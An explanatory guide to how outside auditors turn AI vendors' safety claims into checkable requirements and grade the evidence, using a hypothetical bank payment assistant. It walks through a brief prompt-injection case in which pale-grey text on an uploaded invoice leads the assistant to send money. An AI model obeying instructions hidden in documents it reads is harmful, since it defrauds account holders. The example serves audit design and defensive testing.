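# How outside auditors assess an AI vendor's safety claims, requirement by requirement

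## What does it mean for an outsider to assess a vendor's safety claims?

In a safety audit of an AI system, someone outside the company that supplies it checks whether the company's safety claims are true. The company may claim, for example, that its product refuses dangerous requests or keeps customer records private. The auditor works from a list of requirements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports which ones are met. Buyers, insurers and regulators want these reports because they cannot see most of the relevant facts themselves. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done similar work in other industries, but AI auditing is new and its rules are unsettled.

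On 29 September 2026 the US government launched an AI tool meant to make public services easier to use. At the launch, President Trump said the tool could not "in theory, be hacked into", but he gave no evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). What would give an outsider good reason to believe his claim?

The tool had no track record on the day it launched, so an outsider could not use one to assess the claim. They would first need to know what "hacked into" covers. It covers copying the user database off a server. Arguably, it also covers hiding an instruction in a document so that the tool reads it and reveals another user's details, even though nobody has broken into a server. Testers look for these two attacks in different ways, and evidence about one is almost useless for assessing the other. The words "in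 theory" make the claim even harder to assess, because testing cannot show that an attack is impossible. At most, it shows that certain people, with certain tools and a certain amount of time, tried and failed.

### The system and the companies behind it

A claim about an AI system covers more than the model, the trained program that takes in text and produces more text, though people often hear it as a claim about the model alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists much of what a company adds to the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the company writes for the model), input and output filters, sources the model can search, tools it can operate, memory, limits on use, and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. Switching on one new tool or loosening one filter can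 change the risk a good deal, even if the model stays the same. Staff procedures are also part of the system. If alarms go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, the safeguard works only five days a week, and no test of the model will reveal that.

More than one company usually stands behind such a system. Imagine a software firm that sells a bank an assistant for its customers, able to answer questions and make payments. The software firm is the vendor: it supplies the system and makes the safety claims. It did not train the model, which it rents from an upstream developer such as OpenAI or Google. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it decides which accounts the assistant can touch and who picks up the phone when something goes wrong. The vendor can show an auditor its prompts and filters. It cannot show how the upstream developer trained the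 model, and it may have no idea what the bank's staff do with a warning. (One company can also fill two of these roles, or all three, as when a developer sells its own chatbot and uses it in-house.)

Because of this dependence, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying frontier model or system. They do not think an upstream audit is enough by itself, and they expect high-risk settings to need their own assessments.

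Their paper, though, covers frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose systems perform no more than a year behind the best available. It concentrates on models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay private. It leaves out companies that only deploy or integrate what others have built, but a company that significantly extends a model's capabilities, such as by giving it tools, counts as a developer too. The bank's vendor might just qualify, while a firm that puts its logo and a system prompt on a rented chatbot would not. The paper's vocabulary still applies to such firms, but its recommendations on time and access need more care, because they are meant for companies that have weights to protect from theft and large computing clusters to account for.

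### Who checks, and what the words mean

Engineers and standards bodies have a general name for this kind of work, conformity assessment. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the demonstration that "specified requirements" for a product, process, system, person or body are fulfilled. The guide sorts assessors by their stake in the sale:

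- A first party is the supplier. When the software firm's own engineers attack the assistant before release, that is a first-party assessment.
- A second party is the purchaser or user, here the bank, whose security team might run its own tests before signing the contract.
- A third party is independent of both and has no interest in the transactions between them.

NIST lists government separately because of its special role where regulation sets the requirements. All three parties may test a product, but only a third party can certify one, according to the definition on StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards. A supplier that vouches for its own product issues a declaration of conformity, which may be honest but is still the supplier's own claim.

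In a set of training slides, NIST qualifies "no interest" by noting that the third party has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment, since somebody is paying for it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while third parties may be disinterested but lack the access they need to judge the risk.

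People often confuse four words for assessing safety claims, especially in sales material. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them, and their usage is worth adopting.

- *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The vendor says that the assistant logs every payment; the auditor makes twenty payments and looks for twenty log entries.
- *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Finding out how often the assistant misstates a balance is an evaluation, whether or not the vendor ever claimed anything about balances.
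- *Assessment* is the umbrella term for work that involves either or both, rigorous or informal. A journalist who spends an afternoon trying to confuse the bank's assistant has assessed it.
- *Audit* is much narrower: a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

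What they call frontier AI auditing also requires that a third party do the work and have deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence the access, time and methods can support.

Their definition of an audit includes both checking claims and measuring against standards. Including standards helps because a company can make claims so weak that they are sure to pass. Their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could verify in an hour but from which a buyer would learn nothing. If auditors only checked claims, a vendor would do even better by claiming nothing. Requirements that come from elsewhere, such as a law, a published standard or the buyer's contract, prevent vendors from passing this way.

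### Why one requirement at a time

A requirement is a single condition that must hold, written so that someone can check it. A control is a measure meant to meet a requirement, such as a filter, an approval step or a log. For each requirement, an auditor records one of four results. *Verified* means the auditor has enough evidence, by a standard set beforehand, that the requirement is met. *Unverified* means a claim or control exists but the evidence falls short of that standard, so the claim may or may not be true. *Absent* means the vendor has no claim, control or record that addresses the requirement. *Not met* means the evidence shows a failure. Any recorded shortfall is a finding, which stays open until new evidence resolves it.

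A one-word verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" hides what the auditor tested, though it is quicker to produce than a requirement-by-requirement assessment and a busy buyer would probably prefer it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the major risks lay outside that scope, customers may mistake a limited result for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai argues that buyers need to know which safeguards the assessor examined and which it excluded. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and so has an interest in buyers wanting more of it, but the argument does not depend on Desai's authority. A list of requirements shows the scope of an assessment, provided that it also names what the auditor left out.

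The slides from NIST break conformity assessment into four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it performs, who says so, and what about next week? For the bank's assistant, the answers differ from one requirement to the next, which is another reason to assess each requirement separately. Log entries can show whether the system records payments, but finding out whether staff respond to alarms at weekends takes interviews and rotas. If the vendor changes a filter on Tuesday and leaves the payment log alone for a year, only the result for the filter becomes out of date. An overall verdict would have to be thrown out entirely or, more likely, would stay on the vendor's website even though part of it no longer held.

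Specific findings are also easier to act on than a verdict of "unsafe". If an auditor reports that the filter does not screen uploaded files, whoever maintains the filter knows what to fix.

### What a list can miss

The serious objection to assessing requirements one by one is that a system can meet all of them and still be unsafe. Suppose the bank's assistant meets three requirements: it accurately reads the documents customers upload, it makes payments only for customers who have logged in, and a filter screens every message customers type for attempts to manipulate it. A logged-in customer then uploads an invoice from a stranger, with an instruction in pale grey type at the foot of the page to send a further sum to another account. The assistant reads the instruction accurately and sends the money. All three requirements still hold, because the customer has logged in and the filter screens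 only typed messages, not the invoice.

Brundage and colleagues call this pattern "safe components, unsafe assembly". Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat but enables harm inside software that chains many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, a bad result for the model alone can exaggerate the danger of the product, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

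They treat both as cases of a wider fault, the abstraction error, in which an auditor judges a part correctly and then takes it to stand for the whole. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product while the company runs an internal version with broader permissions. Or a company may guard its public interface well but its stored weights badly, so a thief who takes the weights gets the model without the filters. Auditors also tend to examine whatever is easiest, often without meaning to, and a checklist written in advance can encourage that.

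One reply is to add requirements for the whole system to the list. An auditor can test "No payment leaves an account unless the account holder asked for it" on the assistant as customers actually use it, with every tool and filter switched on. This would catch the invoice if someone thinks to try one. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, take a similar approach, looking for failures that no document mentions and combining small weaknesses into large ones. Brundage and colleagues want such adversarial testing at the core of audits for misuse and security. They also argue that the main unit of analysis should be the whole company, though they concede that this is hard to achieve. Auditing the whole company may be out of proportion for a bank that is buying one product from a small vendor.

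The objection seems to count much more against how auditors fill in the list than against having one. A list is useful for recording what an auditor found, but it is a poor guide to where to look. A single verdict has the same problem, because an auditor who just writes "safe" has also tested some parts and combinations and not others, and the reader cannot tell which.

### Outside auditing in December 2026

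Brundage and colleagues concluded from their survey of the field that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. The nearest thing to an exception was a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

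Since then the largest developers have promised to bring auditors in. On 29 September 2026, the day the government tool launched, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House has since listed SpaceX in xAI's place). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord has four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

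The original text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

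Oddly, a company can meet both deadlines and still have an auditor under contract for a month before it has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is there to check. The standard for the audit is also vague. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That presumably means as the company intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Desai adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

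Little has changed for the bank so far. The upstream developer behind its assistant may have an auditor by New Year, but the bank's vendor signed nothing. Neither the accord nor the December timetable assigns anyone to check the prompts, filters and payment tools that the vendor added, or how the bank's staff respond to alarms.

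## How is a safety claim turned into requirements that can be checked?

Suppose the software firm behind the bank's assistant says on its website, "Our assistant refuses harmful requests." An auditor cannot test that claim as written because it doesn't specify which version of the assistant the firm means, what counts as harmful, who is asking, or whether one failure in ten thousand tries would make the claim false. The auditor has to settle these points before testing, because someone who settles them afterwards can make almost any result look like a pass.

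Auditors find few of the answers in the claim itself. They get the rest from laws, standards, contracts and the vendor's published policies, which differ considerably in what an auditor can hold the vendor to.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes the largest AI developers' published safety policies legally binding. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law probably covers the upstream developer but almost certainly not the bank's vendor.

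The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of its unreleased weights, and its use of third parties to assess risk. An auditor can check that the framework covers all ten and that the company does what it wrote. But a duty to describe an approach is fairly weak. A company that writes "we hire outside testers when we see fit" has described its approach to third parties, and an auditor would struggle to show that it must hire any. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that the law lets the company choose its own standards and methods and then requires the company to follow them.

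Other parts of the law can be turned into yes-or-no checks almost line by line. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish certain details by the time it releases a new frontier model, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor with access to that version could compare it with the published one.

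The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. So an auditor can show that a claim is wrong without showing that the company broke the law. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53's definitions also limit what an auditor can draw from the law. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights generally counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside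 the law. An auditor who cites SB 53 as the source for "the developer reports every serious incident" overstates what the law requires.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further down the supply chain, though much of it does not apply yet. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, turned that single duty into 242 questions, which cover each field of the official template and test whether a summary is complete, consistent and correct, among other things.

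The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, would give an auditor more to check, because they cover matters like logging, human oversight and accuracy. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until they apply, an auditor cannot record a missing log as a breach of them. A buyer who wants the log sooner can ask for it in the contract.

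### Standards, contracts and the vendor's own policy

A standard binds a vendor only when a law or contract adopts it, or when the vendor claims to follow it. If the vendor claims to follow it, an auditor can hold the vendor to every clause.

For a company like the bank, the contract is usually the most useful source of requirements. The bank can specify the exact behaviour it wants, set the numbers and give its auditor a right of access. Governments already buy this way. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST guide, sets out procedures for checking outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. The federal agency sets the requirements in a contract, the contractor responds to them, and the customer decides how deep and broad the assessment should be. *Assessing security requirements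 for specified information*, from Canada's Cyber Centre, applies nearly identical procedures to Canadian government contracts. A small bank has much less bargaining power than a government and may have to take the vendor's standard terms.

An auditor can use the vendor's own policy to hold the vendor only to what the policy says. The policy is still worth reading closely, particularly alongside the vendor's other documents. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that what they tell customers and investors may now be compared with the records that transparency laws require. An auditor can make the same comparison. For example, if the upstream developer's transparency report restricts the model's use in payments but the vendor's sales page advertises payments, the auditor can ask about the conflict before running any tests.

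### NIST's determination statements

Security assessors have long known how to turn a broad requirement into something they can check. The established model is SP 800-53A, NIST's (2022) guide to assessing the security and privacy controls of information systems. It breaks each control into *determination statements*, short propositions that an assessor can find to be true or not. Ross and Pillitteri derived their procedures from the guide, and one of their examples shows the method.

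The requirement concerns privileged accounts, the powerful accounts that administrators use. The assessor must determine whether:

- the organisation has defined which staff or roles may hold privileged accounts;
- the system restricts privileged accounts to those staff or roles;
- the people who hold them must use ordinary accounts for work that has nothing to do with security.

Each statement carries a code that traces it back to the requirement. Three lists of possible evidence follow the statements, one for each method. The assessor can *examine* documents and records (such as the access policy or the list of privileged accounts), *interview* people such as system administrators, or *test* the mechanism by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. Assessors don't have to use every item on the lists.

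The opening statement in the example refers to a blank that NIST calls an organisation-defined parameter, meaning a value that the standard leaves the organisation to set. The assessor checks that the organisation has filled in the blank before checking whether the system complies with the value chosen. A company that never decided who should have administrator accounts fails the first check, and cannot argue later that everyone who has one was meant to have it.

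Ross and Pillitteri allow two results, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second can also mean that the assessor could not get enough information. The four statuses used here for AI claims separate a proven failure from a lack of evidence.

Refusals are harder to check than privileged accounts, though, because an account either has administrator rights or does not. A language model may refuse a request one day and grant a slightly reworded version the next, so determination statements about a model's behaviour usually need to say how often the behaviour occurs and how hard someone tried to make the model fail.

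### Rewriting "our assistant refuses harmful requests"

In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) proposes that a claim is ready for audit when a reader can identify its subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the evidence, the threshold for judging that evidence, and the decision that follows. This is one author's proposal, written for documents that large developers publish, but it works well enough on a sentence from a small vendor's website.

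The auditor first identifies which product the claim covers. "Our assistant" might mean the demonstration on the vendor's site, which has no payment tool, or the product the bank runs, which has one. The auditor then records the version, say 4.2, the upstream model, the system prompt, the filters and the enabled tools. The upstream model is easy to leave out, but if its developer replaces it, the vendor may still call the product 4.2 even though the part that refuses requests has changed.

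The auditor next defines the condition, the threshold and the threat. "Harmful" needs a list of what counts as harmful. "Refuses" needs a required refusal rate, because nobody can promise that a language model will refuse every time. The threat specifies who is asking and how hard they try, since a curious customer typing a blunt question is a different threat from a fraudster with a week to spare. Sources disagree most visibly on thresholds. If a vendor claims to report incidents "promptly", a threshold based on SB 53 would be 15 days for most critical incidents, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, gives 72 hours for RAISE, New York's counterpart to SB 53. The auditor has to pick one and name its source.

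The claim also needs splitting, because it bundles together several things that can fail separately. An assistant might refuse blunt requests and grant disguised ones. It might write "I can't help with that" and send the money anyway, if the text and the payment tool come apart. And an assistant that refused everything would satisfy the claim perfectly while being useless to the bank. Here is one way to rewrite it, with invented numbers:

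1. The vendor has a written list of the kinds of request that the assistant must refuse, with examples, and the list includes help with defrauding an account holder. *Evidence:* the list, its date, and an interview with whoever maintains it.
2. When a logged-in customer plainly asks for something on the list, version 4.2 declines and takes no action towards it in at least 99 of every 100 tries. *Evidence:* the auditor's own test requests, with the replies and the tool logs.
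3. Testers with an ordinary customer's access spend 40 hours disguising such requests, including by hiding them in uploaded documents, and never get the assistant to send a payment. *Evidence:* the testers' notes and the payment records.
4. Version 4.2 refuses no more than 2 in every 100 ordinary banking requests. *Evidence:* a sample of real customer requests, with personal details removed, that the auditor runs again.

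Statement 1 is the organisation-defined parameter, and the others depend on it. Statement 3 describes a bounded effort because no amount of testing can show that an attack is impossible, as with the government tool that supposedly could not be hacked. The bank would set the numbers in its contract, along with what happens when the assistant misses them. Samadi points out that a threshold without a consequence is only a description. The bank might decide to switch off payments if statement 3 fails, and keep them off until the vendor has a fix.

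Naming the evidence in advance also protects against a common problem, where a vendor offers a narrow test as proof of a broad claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. A vendor might point to a high score on a public set of questions about weapons. That score is evidence about requests for help with weapons typed into a chat, but it gives the bank very little evidence about invoices.

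Sometimes no evidence would settle a statement. The bank may want to know that the upstream developer never trained its model on stolen customer records, which the vendor cannot show and an outsider may have no reliable way to test. For disclosure law, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recommends that lawmakers not require disclosures that are impossible to verify unless they also create the processes to support verification. That is sensible advice for lawmakers, but an auditor is better off keeping the statement and marking it as unverified, so the bank knows that nobody could check it.

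In the last step, the auditor checks the requirements that came from sources other than the vendor's claim and lists those that no claim covers. Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four categories that can help the auditor find these gaps: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms that emerge socially, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The vendor's sentence about harmful requests mostly concerns misuse. It leaves out what happens when the assistant misreads £100 as £1,000, whether a thief could copy the chat records, and how the assistant responds to a customer who mentions suicide while asking about debts. The auditor gives each of these its own line in the audit and leaves the space for the claim blank.

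### How many public claims could an outsider check?

Judging by what developers publish, outsiders can check few of their claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and asked whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility and found that only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

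The claims failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the context of the evaluation. A developer can fix ambiguous wording quickly, and it can complete a protocol by publishing the prompts, settings and scoring rules, if it kept them. Missing access is harder to fix, because the developer may have good reasons to hold material back. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which developers report scores, summaries or selected examples without enough material for anyone else to rerun the evaluation. It also acknowledges that the missing material, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, may be sensitive. Developers can sometimes do better. For example, the paper credits Anthropic with using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation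 so that others could reproduce it.

A larger study found a similar weakness with a different measure. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the documents that accompany a released model) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. About 38% were well supported and 20% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. Mahule's 38% and Chaudhury's 21% are not directly comparable because the two studies used different documents and scales.

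Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and the 21% figure is uncertain. It depends on a rubric made for the study, and another reasonable rubric could pass different claims. Samadi's rubric can give partial credit to a redacted passage if the developer explains what it withheld and why, while a strict test of whether an outsider can check the claim today might give none. Scorers also disagree. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit of research papers by a single scorer, says a second scorer could legitimately move two or three of its ratings either way. If three of Chaudhury's claims moved, the result could be anywhere from 16% to 26%. Whether a claim passes can also depend on what counts as "released alongside" it. For two of the twelve papers in the same audit, the most useful details were in the notes attached to the code, so a scorer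 who read only the paper would have given them lower ratings.

The other 79% of claims could still be true. An auditor with access to the developer's test records might confirm many of them within a week. But even with generous allowance for the rubric, most of these claims need rewriting, more evidence or both before a buyer who has only the public documents can check them.

### When the vendor writes its own test

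Holding a vendor to its own policy rewards vendors that promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes this complaint about SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law sets no level of sufficiency for a company's commitments, so a large developer could write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing by way of assessment. The penalty may even make things worse. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, and a precise promise is easier to break than a loose one. A cautious lawyer would presumably strike out the numbers. (ARI has also reported that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments.)

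Defenders of the approach think prescriptive rules would be worse. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California law with its counterparts in New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. A legislature that had fixed a refusal rate in 2024 would probably have picked the wrong test. The law may also turn out less permissive in practice than on paper, because California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be (Singer and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

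ARI's complaint covers two faults that an auditor should treat differently. One is vagueness, where a policy leaves something unspecified, and NIST's method detects this. Samadi examined OpenAI's promise to publish safety results for "major deployments" and marked it down slightly because OpenAI partly decides what counts as major. An auditor using a determination statement such as "the company has defined which deployments are major" would record that gap as a finding, and the company could fix it by adding a sentence.

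A policy can be clear but too weak. If the bank's vendor wrote that its assistant refuses at least half of all requests for help with fraud, an auditor could test that precisely, and an assistant that helped with four in ten of these requests would pass. More careful wording wouldn't fix this, so the auditor needs a criterion from outside the policy, such as a law, a contract or industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's.

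That only partly answers the objection. ARI maintains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, so on many points the outside criterion will be the auditor's own judgement or a best practice that the vendor can dispute. Two competent auditors might choose different numbers, but they can at least show where each number came from and report separately whether the vendor meets its own policy and whether it meets the outside criterion. If the assistant refuses 80 of every 100 requests for help with fraud, it meets the vendor's policy of refusing at least half but not the 99 required by the bank's contract, and the report should record both results.

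## What evidence makes a requirement verified, unverified or absent?

The bank's vendor also tells customers that "large payments always need a person's approval". The bank's contract turns this claim into a requirement that the assistant hold every payment above £1,000 until a member of the bank's staff approves it. When the auditor asks for evidence, the vendor sends a four-page approval policy signed by a director. The policy is good evidence that the vendor meant to build an approval step, weak evidence that version 4.2 has one, and almost no evidence that the step holds payments. If the policy is the only evidence, the auditor should mark the requirement unverified.

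### Choosing a status

Besides verified, unverified, absent and not met, an auditor needs two more labels. *Not applicable* means the auditor has confirmed that the requirement does not concern this system. *Not tested* means the assessment left the requirement out, so the auditor has no view on it. To choose among the six, the auditor can work through these questions in order and stop at the first that gives a status:

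1. Is there evidence that the requirement does not apply to this system? If so, it is not applicable.
2. Did the assessment leave it out? If so, it is not tested.
3. Does the evidence show a failure? If so, it is not met.
4. Does the evidence reach the standard set beforehand? If so, it is verified.
5. Does the vendor have any claim, control or record that addresses it? If so, it is unverified. If not, it is absent.

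The auditor looks for failures before asking whether the evidence meets the standard, because a single £1,200 payment that goes out without approval breaks a rule about every payment. The auditor checks the vendor's controls last because a system sometimes does the right thing without a control. For example, the assistant might respond well to a customer who mentions suicide even though the vendor never considered the possibility. If the auditor's tests meet the standard, the requirement is verified, but the auditor should add that the vendor has no control to make sure the assistant keeps responding well.

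A status should change only when the auditor gets new evidence, or learns that the old evidence no longer describes the system. A vendor's promise is not enough. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024), the security standard for companies that handle card payments, does not count a requirement as in place if its controls are only planned. The assessor checks again once the company has fixed the problem.

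The approval step moves from "unverified" to "verified" when the auditor's evidence meets the standard. If a test payment gets through without approval, the status becomes "not met" and stays there until the auditor has repeated the failed test on a corrected version. When a vendor builds a control that was absent, its status usually changes to "unverified" first, because there is no evidence yet that the control works. A verified requirement can become unverified without anyone finding a fault, for example when the upstream developer replaces the model.

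### Two ways to misread a gap

"Unverified" means that the auditor lacks the evidence to tell whether a requirement is met. If the auditor has only the vendor's policy, the payment approval step gets this label whether it works perfectly or the vendor never built it. Some buyers therefore misread the label when they take it to mean "false". Reading it as "probably fine" is also a mistake, which a salesperson may encourage by saying that the audit found no evidence of a problem. The audit might have found none because nobody tried to get a payment past the approval step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common reasoning flaws in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

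Auditors sometimes mistake a missing document for proof of a missing control. Small vendors often have controls they never wrote down. For example, an engineer may have put a £1,000 limit into the payment code without telling whoever writes the policies. An auditor who found no policy and marked the requirement "absent" would be wrong, because the system does enforce the limit.

Before marking a requirement "absent", the auditor should ask the vendor in writing whether any control addresses it, then look where such a control would be, in this case the payment code and its settings. A careful search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, unlike a missing policy document. A vendor's admission that it has no such control is also good evidence, because vendors rarely report gaps that their products don't have.

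Sometimes the requirement is for the document itself. If the contract says the vendor must keep a written list of the requests its assistant refuses, a missing list is enough to show that the vendor has not met the requirement. An extreme example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US defence department's scheme for its contractors. The *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a contractor to have an up-to-date plan that describes each system under assessment. Without the plan, the recorded result is that the assessor could not complete the assessment.

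### How established schemes treat missing evidence

Security and quality auditors have used status labels for years, but their schemes differ on what to do when evidence is missing.

NIST's guide SP 800-53A, the source of the determination statements, has only two results. In the 2014 edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, "satisfied" means a fully acceptable result, and "other than satisfied" covers both a possible fault and a lack of information. The assessor must also identify which parts of a control were unsatisfactory and which nobody could assess, so a reader who looks beyond the label can tell a possible fault from a lack of information. NIST replaced that edition in 2022, but Ross and Pillitteri kept the same two results in their 2024 guide.

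Under CMMC, an assessor can count a requirement as met only if the evidence is in final form. Drafts, working papers and unapproved policies do not qualify, so a contractor could fail a requirement because a policy is still marked "draft", even if staff have followed it for a year. "Not applicable" also counts as met, and so does a temporary deficiency if the contractor's operational plan includes a review of it and shows progress towards a correction. A requirement that the contractor has not implemented is not met, even if it plans to do so. A buyer who sees "met" in a CMMC result may need to ask whether the requirement was satisfied, not applicable or temporarily deficient.

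PCI DSS separates requirements that do not apply from those nobody checked. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) gives the example of a shop with no wireless equipment. The shop can mark the wireless requirements "not applicable" only after confirming that no wireless technology is part of its card systems or connects to them. If it skips the question, it should mark them "not tested", and even one such answer makes the whole assessment "partial".

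Companies can misuse the "not tested" label. *The New Approach To Reporting*, a set of slides by Cumberland and Holloway from the same council, lists good and bad uses of it. A company that has just installed a new technology can reasonably ask for an assessment of the requirements the technology affects. A company that wants "not tested" results while it corrects its failures is misusing the label.

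ISO audits of management systems work differently, because the auditor certifies how a company runs something, such as its quality control, rather than a particular product. According to the ISO text that European Accreditation quotes, a nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and it is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, describes a typical minor case as a company having a procedure but not always following it. ERA's *Major nonconformity*, a page from the EU's railway agency, says that auditors may classify a nonconformity as major when there is "significant doubt" that effective process control is in place. A serious enough lack of evidence could presumably create that doubt.

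| Scheme | Possible results | What happens when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53A | Satisfied; other than satisfied | Other than satisfied, with the reason in the report |
| CMMC | Met; not met; not applicable | Not met, because "met" requires final evidence; no completed assessment if the system security plan is missing |
| PCI DSS | In place, with or without a substitute control; not in place; not applicable; not tested | Not in place if the requirement needs more testing; not tested if the assessment left it out |
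| ISO management-system audits | Conformity; minor nonconformity; major nonconformity | Possibly a major nonconformity, if there is significant doubt about control |
| The six statuses above | Verified; unverified; absent; not met; not applicable; not tested | Unverified if the vendor has a claim, control or record; absent if the auditor looked and found none |

All four established schemes can give the same label to a broken control and to one that the assessor could not check. This may be good enough for a government department that only needs to decide whether a contractor qualifies, but the bank also has to decide what to ask for next. The vendor needs to repair a broken approval step, whereas an unchecked one may only need a log and a day of testing.

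At least one AI standard takes fixed labels from another standard. ISO/IEC 42006 is for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and routines a company uses to manage its AI. ISO (2025) describes it as building on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard that defines major nonconformities. An auditor certifying such a system would therefore grade its shortfalls as nonconformities. Those grades describe how a company manages its AI, so the company could hold the certificate even if its assistant sent £1,200 without approval.

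The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2025 that technical standards were lacking for tests of the most capable models, which made results hard to compare. "Verified", "unverified" and "absent" do not come from any of the schemes in the table, so an auditor who uses them should define them in the report.

### Designed, installed and working

A control can fail at three stages. The approval step is *designed* if the vendor has specified something that would do the job once built. It is *installed* if it is present and switched on in the version the bank runs. It *works* if it holds the payments it should and releases them only when someone approves. The vendor might design the step well but ship it with the limit set at £10,000 instead of £1,000. Or the installed step might have the right limit but ignore the currency, so that a payment of 900 Kuwaiti dinars, worth well over £1,000, goes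 through without approval.

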